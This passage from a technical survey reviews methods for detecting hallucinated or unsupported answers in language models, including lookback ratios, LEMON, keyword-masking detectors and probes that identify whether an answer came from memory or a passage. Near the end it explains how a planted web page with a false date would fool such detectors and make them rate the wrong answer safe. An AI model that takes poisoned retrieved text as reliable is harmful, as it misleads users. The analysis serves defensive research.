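| Output entropy | 0.637 | 0.671 |
| ReDeEP's two scores, logistic regression | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| The four scores, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.737 |

The paper's headline improvement of 37.5% compares its score of 0.737 with ReDeEP's 0.536, which is barely better than chance. Plain entropy was a stronger baseline, and the gain over it was 0.07. Precision on the larger model was 0.334, so about two thirds of the citations the method flagged were sound.

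Correct citations had higher parametric force than unsupported ones in both models, whereas Sun and colleagues found that strong feed-forward activity went with errors. Dassen and colleagues suggest that memory can corroborate the text as well as override it. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Sun and colleagues measured the change in word probabilities over a whole answer, while Dassen and colleagues measured the size of a vector at a single digit. Together, though, they make it unsafe to treat a large contribution from memory as a warning in itself.

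### New datasets and new models

Most of these results come from classifiers trained and tested on the same kind of data. Chuang and colleagues also tested theirs across tasks. It scored 0.853 when trained on questions and tested on summaries, and 0.820 when trained on summaries and tested on questions. The layer-28 probe scored 0.836 and 0.847 in the same two tests, so neither method was consistently better.

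Those tests supplied the exact boundaries of the supported and unsupported passages, which a deployed system doesn't have. When the classifier judged every window of eight tokens instead, the ratios scored 0.66 in both directions and the hidden states scored 0.58 and 0.59. The hidden states had scored above 0.95 on the task they were trained on. The ratios overfit less, but a score of 0.66 is still weak. In Volodichev and colleagues' later comparison, a simplified version of the ratios was no better than chance on unfamiliar sources.

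Moving to a new model is harder still, because head 13 of layer 30 does not do the same thing in every model. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, and found a correlation of 0.04 between matching positions on the same unsupported token. Chuang and colleagues had already worked around this by fitting a linear map from the heads of Llama 2 13B to those of the 7B model. A classifier trained on the smaller model then scored 0.735 and 0.782 on the larger one across tasks, compared with 0.840 and 0.843 for one trained on the larger model itself.

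LEMON instead removes the dependence on position by using a network that gives the same output however the heads within a layer are ordered. Much like CHARM, it builds a graph of tokens from the attention weights, and it also takes token probabilities as input. Across 16 models and six datasets, covering unsupported answers and attempts to bypass safety training, it beat the strongest baseline on unseen models by up to 14 points of AUROC and added less than 8% to generation time.

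TPA's features would probably transfer badly between models without an adjustment like this. A large contribution from the final normalisation to numerals was a strong sign of an unsupported answer in Llama 2 7B, but a sign of a supported one in Llama 2 13B.

### Words that trigger the wrong memory

Particular words in the prompt can also cause memory to override the text. In an example from *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, given a prompt describing a musician on the Warner Bros. label who was not associated with the act All-Stars. The model chooses Clapton, who was associated with All-Stars, possibly because training tied the label more closely to him than to Stewart.

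They formalise this as a competition between two learned associations, or keys, one leading to the right answer and one to the wrong answer. If the model knows both facts, the odds of a right answer are proportional to

[π(right key) / π(wrong key)] × [P(question | right key) / P(question | wrong key)]

where π is how common the association was in training, and the second ratio is how strongly the question's words go with each key. The formula rests on the assumption that the model inherits these frequencies from its training data.

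Three experiments support the account. In questions about scientists, blanking out a keyword shifted Llama 3.1 8B's preference between two candidates by an average of 0.45 when its answer had been wrong and 0.50 when it had been right, while blanking out a neutral phrase shifted it by less than 0.04. Tong and colleagues then trained three small models further on invented people, varying how often each person appeared with a given institution. The more uneven the exposure, the more a mention of that institution shifted the models' preference towards the person they had seen with it. Finally, they sampled new answers to 91 questions that Llama had answered wrongly. Blanking out the keyword that favoured the wrong candidate raised the share of right answers from 37.9% to 52.4%, and blanking out the one that favoured the right candidate lowered it to 15.4%. Blanking out a random phrase instead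 of the first keyword left the share at 38.0%.

Strong reliance on a word is not a sign of error by itself, since right answers showed at least as much of it. The more useful signal is how the prediction changes when the word is removed. Removing a misleading word shifts the model to the other association, while removing a helpful one mostly leaves it without a clear prediction. The detector masks each pair of adjacent words in turn, deletes the pair with the largest effect, and repeats the process on the remaining words. A logistic regression then uses the changes in the answer's score, along with hidden states, as input.

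Two controls show how much the masking adds. The first uses only the margin, which is the difference between the two candidates' scores before any masking. This is the closest equivalent here to a probability-only calibrator. The second uses hidden states from the unmasked prompt. The table gives AUROC on the scientist questions whose facts the model demonstrably knew. It also gives AUROC on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings for a detector trained only on questions about scientists.

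| Inputs and test | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin only, scientists | 0.653 | 0.525 | 0.586 |
| Hidden states, scientists | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| Hidden states with masking effects, scientists | 0.910 | 0.825 | 0.853 |
| Hidden states, new subjects | 0.854 | 0.695 | 0.627 |
| Hidden states with masking effects, new subjects | 0.896 | 0.832 | 0.829 |

On familiar subjects, most of the gain over the margin comes from hidden states that need no masking. On new subjects, masking adds between 0.04 and 0.20. This is some of the best evidence that attribution by masking still helps with large models. The benefit appears outside the training data, where the older calibrators also had the most to gain.

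The causal account doesn't explain all of the results. Tong and colleagues sort errors by type, and only 11% of those on TriviaQA are cases where a distracting association overrides knowledge the model has. Yet the detector scored 0.949 there with Llama, its best result. This may be because each TriviaQA question came with a fixed pair of candidate answers, one of them right, so the classifier could partly answer the question itself. When the classifier had no information about the other candidate, its AUROC on TriviaQA fell by 0.02 to 0.07. A detector trained on TriviaQA and tested on DROP, where the model reads a passage, averaged only 0.72.

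Using attention or gradients to choose what to mask reduces the computation. One version divides the prompt into 12 blocks, ranks them by attention from the two candidate answers, and masks only within the top six. The other ranks sentences by the gradient of the margin. In a timing test, the full method used 74 masked copies per question, compared with Ye and Durrett's 2,048, while the attention and gradient versions used 39 and 38. They cut running time by 37% and 31%; the gradient version saved less because it needs two backward passes. With Llama, neither version lowered AUROC by more than 0.007 on the datasets the detector was trained on. On new subjects, the shortcuts lowered AUROC for the other two models. With Qwen, it fell from 0.848 to 0.761 using attention and to 0.811 using gradients.

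### Probes that identify the source

A classifier can also learn to name the source itself, without predicting errors. The difficulty is finding answers whose source is known. Earlier work used passages that contradicted the model's memory, but then a probe may learn how the model settles conflicts instead of where the answer came from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, made sure that only one source was available:

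1. Take a Wikipedia passage and choose a name in it.
2. Ask the model for the name without the passage, in three ways. If any attempt succeeds, the model knows it.
3. If the model knows the name, delete it from the passage, so that the model has to use memory.
4. If the model doesn't know it, leave it in and delete some other name, so that the model has to use the passage.
5. Add an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, and record the hidden states while the model completes it.

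This gave about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main probe blends the layers with learned weights and applies a logistic regression:

p(memory) = σ(w · Σ αₗhₗ + b)

Here hₗ is the hidden state at layer l, and the weights αₗ sum to 1. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two sources, was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. A probe on the final layer alone reached only about 0.84 at the first token. Classifiers given only the passage text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording carries only a little information about the source.

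The probes kept an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.99 on SQuAD and on WebQuestions, a set of questions without passages. But every SQuAD example had a passage and needed it, and no WebQuestions example had one, so a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would have done as well. Brink and colleagues therefore paired questions the model could answer from memory with random paragraphs. The probe attributed 92% of those answers to memory, so it was not just detecting a passage. When an unrelated paragraph happened to contain the answer's exact words, the probe's score fell to 0.724, and the score of a small neural network used in its place fell to 0.541, near chance. On passages that contradicted the model's memory, macro-F1 was 0.77 to 0.81, better than an earlier probe trained on such conflicts.

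They then tested whether using the wrong source leads to errors. When the model could answer from memory but was given an irrelevant paragraph, answers that the probe traced to the paragraph were wrong up to about 70% more often than answers traced to memory. When the question needed its paragraph, answers traced to memory were wrong about 30% more often than answers traced to the paragraph. These increases are relative, so a 70% increase would raise an error rate of 20% to 34%.

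A mismatch is a warning sign, but checking for one would catch few errors. If the 92% and the 70% applied to the same answers, the 8% with the wrong source would contain about 13% of all errors, whatever the overall error rate. The rest would come from answers with the right source, because a model can pick the wrong name from the right paragraph or remember a fact incorrectly. Brink and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the source as one diagnostic signal among several.

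### When reliance on the passage signals an error

In that experiment, the researchers knew which source each question needed, because they had chosen the passages. A deployed system doesn't have that information. Like the overlap check on written explanations, these features should fail when the model copies a false passage or gives a right answer from memory. If a model learned in training that Halden opened its second mill in 1871, but a planted page says 1884, ReDeEP and the lookback ratio would probably rate 1884 as safe and flag 1871 as unsupported. A page about Corwen's mill, retrieved by mistake, would cause the same errors.

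As with reliance on shared words, a calibrator has to learn from labelled answers whether reliance on the passage is a good or bad sign, and this depends on how often the passages are bad. Suppose answers from a good passage are right 90% of the time, answers from memory are right 60% of the time, and answers from a bad passage are never right. If a share b of the passages is bad, and the model relies on good and bad passages equally often, answers from the passage are right 0.9 × (1 − b) of the time. Reliance on the passage is then a good sign when b is below one third, uninformative at one third, and a bad sign above it. A calibrator trained on a collection with few bad passages would rank answers backwards on one where well over a third are bad.

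The published tests mostly avoid unreliable passages. Chuang and colleagues study texts that contain the right facts, Sun and colleagues use only accurate and relevant documents, and *TPA* leaves noisy and adversarial retrieval to future work. Their scores measure whether an answer is faithful to its text, which is the same as being correct only when the text itself is correct.

When the text can be trusted, checking answers directly against it may also work better than using internal signals. Tong and colleagues gave a separate fact-checking model the full profiles of both scientists in each question. Comparing how well the profiles supported each candidate gave an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.794 for their masking detector, which had no profiles. When the text can't be trusted, running the question once more without the passage would show whether the model's answer from memory differs from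 the passage, but not whether 1871 or 1884 is the right date.
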